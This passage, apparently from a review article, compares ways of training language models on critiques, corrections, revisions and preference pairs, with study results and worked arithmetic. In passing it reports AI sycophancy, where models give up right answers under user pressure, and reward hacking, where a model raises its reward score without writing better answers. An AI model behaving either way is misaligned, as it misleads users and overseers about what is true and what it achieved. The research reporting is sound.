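The main score was the share of critiques whose corrected solution was right. It rose from 39.7% to 50.0% when all the original solutions were wrong, and from 57.7% to 62.1% on an even mix of right and wrong solutions. On the original model's own solutions, it rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%. A critic could score well by ignoring the solution it was given and solving the problem again. Tang and colleagues also tested whether the critic could find the first wrong step, and the gain there is better evidence that its ability to criticise improved. On that test, a score that balances performance on right and wrong solutions rose from 37.8%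 to 45.0%.

Training a critic on critiques written with a reference solution worked better than the alternatives. With the full training set, 58.3% of the corrected solutions were right, compared with 55.1% for a critic trained on critiques written without a reference. The figure was only 49.0% for a critic trained on errors that a model had inserted into correct solutions, apparently because those errors were simple and repetitive. These comparisons are all between kinds of critique, so they don't show whether training on the correct solutions alone would have worked as well.

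### Bugs inserted by people

Inserted errors had worked better in an earlier OpenAI project, in which people wrote the errors. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to help people find mistakes in code. Contractors edited programs written by ChatGPT to add subtle bugs, described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic sometimes missed it. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. As with InstructGPT, a reward model trained on these rankings supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers did not test whether the critiques led to better revisions.

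Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, and over 80% of the time when people had inserted the bugs. CriticGPT also found substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

However, CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how often this happened by generating 28 critiques and choosing one by its predicted rating plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques reported more real bugs but also more false ones. The researchers say they don't know which balance would be best for training.

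Teams of people and models offered a better trade-off. Contractors started with CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The resulting critiques were more complete than critiques people wrote alone, and contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's. They were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so people helped mostly by removing bad comments.

In another test, CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic therefore helped find overlooked faults, but about three quarters of its reports didn't reveal a serious one. A model that revises its answers automatically may act on those reports, which a person could discard.

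### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The reviser from the earlier example repairs half of the flagged wrong answers and breaks 40% of the flagged right ones.

| Out of 100 answers | 70 right at first | 90 right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 24 | 8 |
| Repaired | 12 | 4 |
| Right answers flagged | 14 | 18 |
| Broken | 5.6 | 7.2 |
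| Net change | +6.4 | −3.2 |

The same rates help a weaker model and harm a stronger one, as in the earlier example of a critical prompt. When the model starts with 90 right answers, 18 of the 26 alarms are false.

If *w* is the share of wrong answers, revision repairs 0.8 × 0.5 × *w* and breaks 0.2 × 0.4 × (1 − *w*). These are equal when *w* is one sixth, so this critic helps a model with an initial accuracy below about 83% and harms one above it. If the rates stay the same over further rounds, accuracy moves towards 83% from either side. On a test where the model gets 98 of 100 answers right, one round would lower its score to about 91.

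In CTRL's experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder initially passed 77.8% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks. After five rounds of critiques from GPT-4o, it had repaired 4.3% of all the programs but broken 7.6%, so its score fell to 74.6%. On the much harder CodeContests problems, five rounds of GPT-4o's critiques raised its score from 7.9% to 12.5%.

As models get better at answering the first time, their critics need to raise fewer false alarms. In the example, if the critic flagged 5% of right answers instead of 20% and still caught as many wrong ones, the loss of 3.2 would become a gain of 2.2. CriticGPT's trade-off suggests that a critic with fewer false alarms might also catch fewer wrong answers.

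### Is a wrong correction worse than a wrong critique?

When a critique wrongly faults a correct answer, the model has to find a replacement answer itself. It may look for the supposed fault, fail to find one and keep its answer. A false correction supplies the replacement, so the model only has to copy it. But a specific claim such as "25% of $60 is $20" is easier to check than a vague remark that line 2 uses the wrong method.

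The balance also depends on how much accurate feedback helps. Suppose the same critic instead wrote corrections that repaired 80% of the flagged wrong answers but broke 60% of the flagged right ones. A model that started with 70 right answers would gain 10.8, more than the 6.4 it gained from critiques. One that started with 90 would lose 4.4, compared with 3.2 from critiques. These rates are invented, but they show that corrections could be better than critiques for a weak model and worse for a strong one, even when the verdicts are equally accurate.

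The closest evidence comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users who are wrong. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that for short factual answers, models are persuaded almost entirely by the alternative answer a user states. Challenges that stated no alternative still made models abandon right answers, and didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. For questions like these, a verdict without a correction does harm with no offsetting benefit, but a wrong correction is more persuasive.

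Other models behave differently. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares stated wrong opinions with objections that have no content. For Mistral-7B, empty objections had the weakest effect of any condition, changing 10.7% of the answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, they changed 38.6%, compared with 32.8% for a stated opinion. The opinion figure counts a question if any of the wrong opinions changed the answer, so it should overstate the effect of a single opinion.

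Larger models also vary in how they respond to challenges. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models in about 760,000 replayed conversations, comparing each conversation that included a challenge with a copy that left it out. The ranking of models by how often they gave way when a user asserted the opposite verdict was almost unrelated to the ranking when a user only questioned the answer. On questions with a known answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without any written work.

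That contrast suggests that the effect of a false critique depends on whether the model checks it. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that an uninformative challenge can lead a model to correct itself if its reply is long enough for it to reason before answering, and to give in otherwise. Reasoning models might therefore cope better with false critiques than the older models used in most experiments on critics.

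These studies test objections from users, which are usually cruder than a trained critic's mistakes because a critic can invent a detailed and plausible fault. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) comes closer to testing such mistakes, with objections that range from a bare denial to a named answer with fabricated support. A direct comparison would also need a false explanation that names no answer, and the same explanation with a false correction added.

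Training models to resist feedback is only a partial solution, since they already fail to use much of the accurate feedback they get. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving up a right answer under pressure without evidence from correcting a wrong one in response to evidence, and argues that training against the first can damage the second. *ReCrit* (2026) trains the reviser both to keep right answers and to correct wrong ones. It bases the reward on how the answer changed, because a reward for the final answer alone treats a model that abandoned a right answer the same as one that never had it. It also chooses at random whether the feedback opposes or supports the first answer, so an objection is no evidence of a mistake and the model has to check the answer.

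## Fine-tuning on corrections, on revisions and on critiques

Developers who fine-tune a model on feedback must first choose the text it will imitate, which could be a correction from a person or another model, the model's own revision after feedback, or the critique itself.

In training on corrections or revisions, the prompt contains only the question, so the model learns to give a good answer straight away. When the model trains on critiques, the prompt also includes a flawed answer, and the model learns to point out what is wrong with it, for instance that line 2 takes 25% of the wrong price. It is less obvious why learning to write critiques would help the model solve the $120 problem.

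### Imitating revisions

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, introduced a method for training on revisions, which they later named imitation learning from language feedback. They used it to improve summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site:

1. A model summarises a post, and a person writes feedback on the summary.
2. The model receives the post, the summary and the feedback, and writes 20 revisions.
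3. A program picks the revision whose meaning is closest to that of the feedback.
4. Fine-tuning pairs the post with the chosen revision and leaves out the feedback.

The researchers wrote feedback on 100 summaries and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revised summaries. Human judges preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to those written by Reddit users in 51% of comparisons, against 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries. The test used only 100 posts and the standard errors were 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

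The third step works only if the feedback resembles a good answer. Scheurer and colleagues chose this step because feedback often describes the ideal text. Such feedback is directive, so the model learned at least partly from corrections.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) ran a larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, for which they hired annotators to comment on the most important fault in each of 5,000 summaries. 77% of the comments were about coverage, and it is hard to say that a summary omits something without naming what is missing. Selecting revisions by their similarity to the feedback no longer yielded better ones, so the researchers had a model judge whether each of five revisions had incorporated the feedback, and they kept the one with the highest probability of "yes".

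The annotators also wrote their own ideal summary of each post, which allows a direct comparison between revisions and human-written corrections. The table shows how often judges preferred each trained model's summaries to human-written ones in two separate rounds.

| Text that GPT-3 imitated | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| unrevised summaries | 27.3% | – |
| annotators' own summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
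| revisions | 31.3% | 36.0% |

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on revisions works better than fine-tuning on human summaries. But the standard errors are nearly 2 points, and the advantage shrank to 0.6 points in the second round, so it seems safer to call the result a tie. Even a tie is surprising, because the human summaries were generally better than the revisions. They covered the main point of the feedback 74% of the time, compared with 57% for the chosen revisions, even though the human writers weren't asked to address it.

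It is also unclear how much the feedback contributed. Judges preferred the model's rewritten summaries to the originals 59.4% of the time when it had no feedback, compared with 63.9% when it did (and 69.1% after selection). The study did not include a model fine-tuned on the rewrites made without feedback. Writing feedback also saved little time over writing a correction. Annotators took about 183 seconds to write a comment and 196 to write a summary, but only 62 to choose the better of two summaries.

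The researchers trained a reward model on those quick comparisons, had the model that had learned from revisions write 64 summaries of each post, and kept the one with the highest score. Judges preferred these to human summaries 50.8% of the time, compared with 45.1% when the reward model was used to choose among 64 summaries from an earlier OpenAI model. This suggests that the gains from the two kinds of feedback add to each other, but nobody reported whether a model fine-tuned on the annotators' summaries would have gained just as much from choosing the best of 64.

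### Revised programs

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to short Python tasks, where software tests can check the revisions. The model was the 6.1-billion-parameter CodeGen-Mono. For tasks it had failed in all 30 attempts, annotators picked one of its wrong programs, described what was wrong and how to fix it, and then repaired the program with as few edits as possible.

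One program was supposed to add the three smallest positive numbers in a list, but it added the three smallest numbers of any kind. The feedback that it "needs to disregard negatives and 0" is directive, although it contains no code.

CodeGen-Mono could hardly use such comments at first, so Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of it to revise programs, using feedback and human repairs for 44 tasks. This copy produced at least one working revision for 78 of 128 other tasks. They fine-tuned the original model on those 78 programs and compared this with fine-tuning on other programs for the same tasks.

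| Programs that the model imitated | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26% | 59% |
| reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| human repairs of the model's programs | 33% | 68% |
| revisions by the trained copy | 36% | 68% |

With only 100 test tasks, the 3-point difference between revisions and human repairs may well be chance. The 14-point difference between revisions and reference solutions is less likely to be chance. The human repairs, which are local corrections, did nearly as well as the revisions. Staying close to the model's own program seems to have mattered much more than whether the model or a person made the change.

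In another test, InstructGPT wrote both the feedback and the revisions, and training on them gave a pass@1 of only 19% to 25%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the poorer feedback, some of which was irrelevant or wrong. But the revisions also came from a different model, so unfamiliar code could have contributed to the low scores.

These results date from 2022 and 2023 and come from models that struggled to follow feedback at all. When Scheurer and colleagues asked GPT-3 models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the 175-billion-parameter version succeeded 38.5% of the time and every smaller version less than 10%. The studies are now useful mainly for comparing kinds of training text.

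### Why the model's own words may be easier to learn

Suppose two correct solutions to the $80 problem are each 20 tokens long. One is the model's own revision. The model assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of the two tokens that make the repair and 0.9 to each of the other 18. The second solution is from a textbook. It also has two tokens that make the repair, but its different order and wording make eight more tokens unlikely. The model assigns 0.2 to each of these ten tokens and 0.9 to each of the other ten.

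The probability that the model writes the whole text is the product of these numbers:

- own revision: 0.9¹⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.006, or about 1 in 170;
- textbook solution: 0.9¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000004, or about 1 in 28 million.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of each token in the text. The model computes probabilities from scores, and training pushes up the score of a token with probability *p* in proportion to 1 − *p*, so unlikely tokens get the strongest push. In the revision, 18 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the 2 tokens that make the repair have a probability of 0.2. The pushes add up to 18 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, and nearly half of that goes to the repair. In the textbook solution, 10 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and 10 have a probability of 0.2, so the pushes add up to 10 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9. Less than a fifth of that total goes to the repair, and most of it goes to the textbook's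 phrasing.

(This is a simplification. Pushes on different tokens can cancel or reinforce each other once they reach the parameters. And a text that the model would have written anyway is very easy to learn but teaches it nothing.)

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect by measuring perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability per token. In the example, it is 1.3 for the revision and 2.4 for the textbook solution. The three sets of programs had similar distributions, but the reference solutions had more programs with a perplexity above 100. This is consistent with the reference solutions' poor result but doesn't prove that high perplexity caused it.

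GPT-3 gave the revisions higher probabilities than the annotators' summaries, with typical token probabilities of about 0.25 and 0.20. Yet the model fine-tuned on revisions ended up further from the original GPT-3. Scheurer and colleagues measured the KL divergence, which is 0 if two models give every text the same probability, and got 1.10 for revisions and 0.55 for human summaries. They had expected the reverse. They used text generated from an empty prompt, which may be a poor guide to how the models differ on summaries, but the result counts against the idea that training on text that is already likely under a model always changes it less. The same question matters for self-distillation, where the training text comes from the model itself.

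### Imitating the critique

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on critiques and then had them answer new questions in the ordinary way. Each training example has a question *x*, an answer *y* that may be wrong, and a critique *c*. Fine-tuning maximises

log P(*c* | *x*, *y*),

so the model learns to produce the critique and gets no training on the answer. At test time it receives only a question and writes only an answer.

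The questions came from WebInstruct, a collection taken from educational websites and quizzes, about two thirds of it mathematics. Other language models had extracted and polished the answers, and many were wrong. The paper reports that more than half of the answers were wrong, but also that GPT-4o judged about 56% of them right. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer, ending with a verdict.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three 7-billion-parameter models on 50,000 examples of each kind. The figures are average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, from school to competition level.

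| Text that the model imitated | DeepSeek-Math | Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| answers that GPT-4o had approved | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o's own answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques gave the best average for all three models. The averages give small tests as much weight as large ones, and on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math solved only two more problems when trained on critiques than when trained on GPT-4o's answers. But on the much larger MATH set, it scored 80.2% with critiques and 73.2% with GPT-4o's answers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

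Wang and colleagues then varied the ingredients for Qwen2.5-Math:

- With critiques of the model's own answers instead of those in WebInstruct, the average was 55.1%.
- With critiques by GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, it was 52.0%.
- With shorter critiques, about as long as ordinary answers, it was 55.2%, so length explains little of the gain.
- With questions and answers from two other collections, it was 53.3% and 53.2%, against 37.5% and 47.3% for imitating the answers in those collections.
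- Mixing in 50,000 good solutions from another source lowered it to 54.8%.

The method also worked despite errors in the critiques. The researchers read 50 of them and found that about 20% were inaccurate, including some where a right answer was marked wrong and others where a wrong answer was marked right.

The training took little compute. Eight processor-hours brought Qwen2.5-Math to 50.2% on five of the tests, close to the 50.9% of a model trained by reinforcement learning for 1,152 processor-hours. The eight hours don't include the compute GPT-4o used to write the critiques.

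### Does critiquing beat imitating?

A model trained to critique in this way is still imitating, because it learns to reproduce GPT-4o's critiques token by token, just as the comparison model learns to reproduce GPT-4o's answers. The results therefore show which kind of text is better to imitate, although the paper's subtitle claims that learning to critique is more effective than learning to imitate.

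Only the row with GPT-4o's own answers is a fair comparison, since the other answers came from weaker models. Training on critiques scored higher than training on GPT-4o's answers by 3.5 points for DeepSeek-Math, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 and 6.7 for Qwen2.5-Math. The gain from GPT-4o-mini's critiques is harder to interpret, because the study didn't train any model on GPT-4o-mini's answers.

The critiques also contain corrections. GPT-4o had to explain briefly whether the answer was correct, and its instructions did not forbid corrections. One sample answer says that mitosis, a type of cell division, produces eggs and sperm, and the critique makes a local correction by stating that meiosis produces them. Another critique recalculates the roots of a quadratic equation line by line, but approves a wrong result. A model that imitates such texts practices solving problems as well as judging answers.

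Imitating answers may also have done harm that imitating critiques avoided. Qwen2.5 scored 85.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before this training, 77.4% after training on GPT-4o's answers, and 88.8% after training on critiques instead. Since the critique examples never show the model how to respond to a question presented alone, it may have kept more of its own way of answering.

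*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025), an extension by two of the same researchers, makes this more plausible. They collected many different solutions to a single problem and fine-tuned models on stronger models' critiques of them. They report that one problem was enough to improve reasoning, and that the choice of problem mattered little. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the critiques probably brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Another kind of text might do that too.

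A controlled comparison of training targets could separate these explanations. Three models would be trained on the same questions and flawed answers: one to produce a critique that contains no part of the correction, one to produce only the correction, and one to produce both. *Critique Fine-Tuning* does not include this comparison.

### Varying only the target

Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came close to running this control in *Beyond Corrected Actions*. They trained agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools and talking to a user. The tasks were customer service for an airline and a shop (τ²-Bench) and finding and buying a product in a simulated online store (WebShop).

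Each model first attempted the training tasks. An expert, Gemma 4 31B, then reviewed every step, and for each wrong action it wrote a critique and the action it would have taken instead. The training prompt included the wrong action and a fixed message saying it was wrong. The target was the corrected action, the critique, or the critique followed by the corrected action. All the models also trained on their correct steps, with a low weight. In the tests, the models were not told about their mistakes and wrote no critiques.

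The figures are the shares of test tasks completed.

| Tasks and model | Untrained | Correction | Critique | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 37.0% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 49.3% | 53.2% | 52.1% |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 67.0% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 57.6% | 59.3% | 60.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 55.9% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
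| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 58.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 57.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 58.9% |

Critiques beat corrections in all eight cases, by 5.0 points on average, or 3.1 without the case with the largest gap. Adding critiques to corrections raised success by about 7 points on average, while adding corrections to critiques raised it by about 2.

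This is the best evidence so far that a critique can be a better training target than a correction, even though the correction contains the right action. But it doesn't show that explanations work without the correction. The expert had access to reference actions and the marking criteria, so its critiques may often have named the right action. When Zeng and colleagues withheld this information from the expert, success fell by 7.5 points on average for the three smaller models. That could be because the critiques became less accurate or because they revealed the right action less often. The targets also weren't matched for length, and a critique may offer more text to learn from than a single action.

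Zeng and colleagues also trained the smaller models on the expert's own successful attempts, which served as reference solutions. On τ²-Bench, this worked slightly better than critiques with corrections for the two Gemma models (50.4% and 53.8%) but worse for Nemotron (53.3%). On WebShop, it left the models worse than no training, as the reference programs could. Success fell to between 15% and 19% because the trained models kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, although the expert itself completed 53.1% of these tasks.

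A related control tests whether the content of a critique matters during training. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) puts the critique in the training prompt and trains the model to write an improved answer. On two sets of competition problems, training with critiques unrelated to the problem gave worse results than training with a meaningless placeholder, so the model does use the critique's content. Putting mismatched critiques into Critique Fine-Tuning would show whether the content also matters when the critique is the training target.

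### Without a stronger teacher

In two rows of the table above, Gemma 4 31B criticised its own actions. Learning from those critiques raised its success rate by 4.3 points on τ²-Bench and 7.3 on WebShop. It had no stronger model to learn from, but the training still used privileged information about the task.

In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) also trained reasoning models without a stronger teacher. Each model answered mathematics problems and criticised its answers, and the researchers used the known results to keep only accurate critiques. They then fine-tuned the model either on these critiques or on the same number of its own correct solutions. The model wrote both sets of training text, so familiarity with the wording can't easily explain a difference in their effects.

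| Model | Untrained | Own solutions | Own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.0% | 41.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 47.2% | 46.1% | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.5% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 68.1% | 68.6% | 69.8% |

These are averages over four tests, two of which have only 30 problems. Training on critiques did better each time, but by 0.8 to 2.6 points, far less than in most of the comparisons with GPT-4o as the critic. For the two smallest models, it changed almost nothing. The critiques also included long reasoning in which the model could solve the problem again, so even here the target may have contained a full correction.

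### Writing critiques after training

In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, a model trained on critiques did worse when it also criticised its own answers at test time. With the same low level of randomness, Qwen2.5-Math solved 78.8% of the MATH problems directly, 77.2% when it criticised its solution within the same response, and 77.9% when it criticised the solution separately and could start again up to eight times. The model missed real errors and rejected right answers.

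Scheurer and colleagues got similarly disappointing results with summaries. They trained GPT-3 to write the feedback and then the revision, and it had to do both at test time. Judges preferred its summaries to human ones 26.1% of the time, about 10 points less than when it was trained on revisions alone. Zeng and colleagues' agents learned from the same kind of combined target and did well, but they never had to write the critique during a task. Errors in the feedback GPT-3 wrote at test time may therefore have caused its worse results.

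*Double-Checker* (2025) trains the model to act on critiques and keeps the critique step at test time. Each critique contains an analysis, a verdict and suggestions for improvement, so the model learns to write itself directive feedback. If an answer is wrong, the training example continues from the critique to a new attempt, and if it is right, the example effectively ends with the verdict that the answer is correct. At test time, the program stops when the model gives that verdict.

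## Preference judgements compared with corrections

In preference training, a rater compares answers and doesn't need to write a correction or critique. Given two answers to the $80 problem, one ending in $80 and the other in $75, the rater marks the second as better. This judgement is non-directive and fixed in form.

The pair as a whole can still contain a correction, because the preferred answer here is right and training makes it more likely. But the rater can only choose between the answers given. If those were $80 and $85, both wrong, marking the first as better would still favour a wrong answer.

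### Turning choices into scores

Most preference training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and assumes that

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one answer scores 1 point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, its chance rises to 95%. The model's probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so they reflect which answer is better, not whether either is good.

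A reward model learns these scores from labelled pairs. If *w* marks the preferred answer and *l* the rejected one, training minimises

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*_w) − *r*(*x*, *y*_l)),

which falls as the preferred answer's lead grows. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

The reward model has to infer the raters' reasons from many pairs, and it can infer the wrong ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a typical failure in which many of the preferred answers are detailed or polite, so the reward model can give extra credit for these qualities even where they are irrelevant. *CDRRM* (2026) adds that such a score is opaque and invites reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score without writing better answers.

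Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It puts the following reward into the same loss:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *β* log(π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, π_ref is the same probability before training, and *β* sets the scale. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in reward is then 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14. The formula converts this to only a 53% chance of preference, so training keeps widening the gap.

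The gap can also widen when both answers become more likely or both become less likely, as D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. In their example, the preferred answers deserve 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model already writes answers that deserve 9. Making the preferred answers more likely could then make the model worse.

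### Different sets of options

Comparisons and corrections fit into one mathematical framework, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each piece of feedback to a robot as a choice from a set of options *C*, and assume that a person chooses option *c* with probability

P(*c* | *r*, *C*) = exp(*β r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*β r*(*c*′)),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in the set. The reward *r*(*c*) belongs to the robot behaviour that the option stands for. This *β* is different from the one in DPO. It measures how reliably the person picks the best option, and at 0 the choice is random. With two options and a *β* of 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

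For a comparison, the set contains the two behaviours the person saw. For a correction, it contains every way the person could have pushed the robot off its path, and for a demonstration, every path the person could have shown.

In one of Jeon and colleagues' illustrations, a robot has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. A person compares two paths that both end at the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug. The robot learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal. It would learn about both from a demonstration, because the person could have shown a path that ended elsewhere. A correction along the way shows that the rug matters but provides no information about the goal, because every corrected path still ends there.

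The amount of information also depends on the person's care. Suppose there are eight possible edits to a wrong answer, all equally likely to be the right one. A perfect editor's choice carries log₂8 = 3 bits, while a choice between two answers carries at most 1. A careless editor might pick the right edit half the time and otherwise pick one of the seven wrong ones at random. The correction then carries

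3 − 1 − 0.5 × log₂7 ≈ 0.6 bits,

which is less than a reliable comparison. The 1 is the uncertainty about whether the edit is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which edit is right if this one isn't.

The careless editor would also make mistakes in comparisons. If the right edit has a reward of 1 and the others 0, this editor's *β* is about 1.9, and the formula predicts that the editor will choose the right edit over a wrong one seven times in eight. That comparison carries about 0.46 bits. Carelessness therefore reduces the correction's advantage from three times as much information as a comparison to 1.3 times. Corrections also take longer, about three times as long as comparisons in Scheurer and colleagues' larger study.

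These calculations assume that the developer knows which options the person considered. Jeon and colleagues warn that this assumption can be wrong when nobody listed the options. Someone who shortens a paragraph may never have thought of deleting it, so it would be a mistake to infer that they wanted to keep it.

They also ran simulations in which the robot asked for whichever kind of feedback it expected to be most informative. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little about the reward, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustments. InstructGPT's training used the same order.

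### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared more kinds of feedback, but used simulated bodies and cars instead of language models. Of its ten environments, six involve learning to move a body, such as a two-legged walker or a swimmer, three are driving tasks, and one is a robot-arm task. A program generated all the feedback using the true reward and expert agents.

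| Feedback | What the program supplied |
|---|---|
| Rating | a score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | the better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | an expert's behaviour |
| Correction | an expert's behaviour from the same starting point, if it earned more |
| Description | the average reward for a group of similar situations and actions |
| Descriptive preference | the better of two such groups |

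Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind of feedback and then trained new agents on the learned rewards. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations produced the best ones in the swimmer environment. In three environments, agents trained on some kinds of feedback matched the expert. In others, including the swimmer, agents trained on every kind of feedback did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

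The researchers then added errors of comparable size to each kind of feedback. In HalfCheetah, a running task, descriptions held up best. Moderate errors made the reward model less accurate but sometimes led to better agents, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the errors mainly affected nearly equal pairs, so the reward model learned mostly from pairs with a clear difference.

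They also averaged the rewards from all six models. In HalfCheetah, this did as well as the best single kind of feedback. In the two-legged walker environment, it did no better than the single kinds did on average, and sometimes worse. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a few well-chosen kinds works better than combining all six.

The results from Metz and colleagues are weak evidence that descriptions are better than corrections for language models. Their descriptions contained average true rewards for thousands of groups of situations, which a person could not easily supply. Their corrections replaced a whole stretch of behaviour, so they were closer to full corrections than to local ones. They also trained on the corrections with the Bradley-Terry loss, as pairs in which the expert's version is preferred. This loss captures which version is better, but not that the expert passed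 over every other possible change.

### Making a preference pair by correction

Developers can build the same kind of pair for a language model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their method CLAIR, short for contrastive learning from AI revisions. They compared it with three other ways of making pairs, using 32,000 prompts and Llama 3 8B Instruct as the model in training:

- **CLAIR.** Llama wrote an answer, and GPT-4 Turbo improved it with as few changes as possible. The revision became the preferred answer.
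- **Judged pairs, own answers.** Llama wrote two answers, and GPT-4 Turbo picked the better one.
- **Judged pairs, others' answers.** Other models, most of them weaker than Llama, wrote both answers.
- **Stronger model preferred.** GPT-4 Turbo answered the prompt without seeing Llama's attempt, and its answer always won.

The last set uses reference solutions, so it separates the benefit of a stronger model from the benefit of a small edit.

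A small edit should make it easier for a model to learn what made the revised answer better. In the $80 problem, a minimal revision keeps line 1, so the model assigns that line the same probability in both answers and it cancels out of the DPO loss. The answers differ in line 2. Two independent answers may also differ in tone, length and layout, and the label doesn't show which difference made one better. But CLAIR's edits weren't perfectly targeted. In one sample, GPT-4 Turbo corrected the number of Paris restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a remark about the city's culinary fame.

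The next table shows the gains on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero is a loss D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed to raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.65 |
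| Judged, own answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |
| Judged, others' answers | +1.10 | +0.80 | −1.95 |
| Stronger model preferred | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |

CLAIR produced the largest gain, but only with APO-zero. With DPO, judged pairs of the model's own answers did much better than CLAIR. The figures also overstate the gains, because each comes from whichever of 18 versions saved during training scored highest on the test itself. Averaged over all 18, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points, and the best result for any other set of pairs was 1.60.

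CLAIR had a smaller advantage on a second version of the test, where its best gain was 5.95 points, compared with 5.35 for judged pairs of the model's own answers. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, judged pairs did better, with a gain of 7.63 points compared with 5.08 for CLAIR.

In the imitation column, reference solutions worked better than revisions, which is surprising because the experiments with Python programs found the reverse. The second version of the test gave the same result as the first (5.05 points for reference solutions and 2.70 for revisions). When training used both answers in the pair, revisions worked far better. Small edits may therefore help mainly because the model can compare the edited text with the original.

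### Edits based on people's complaints

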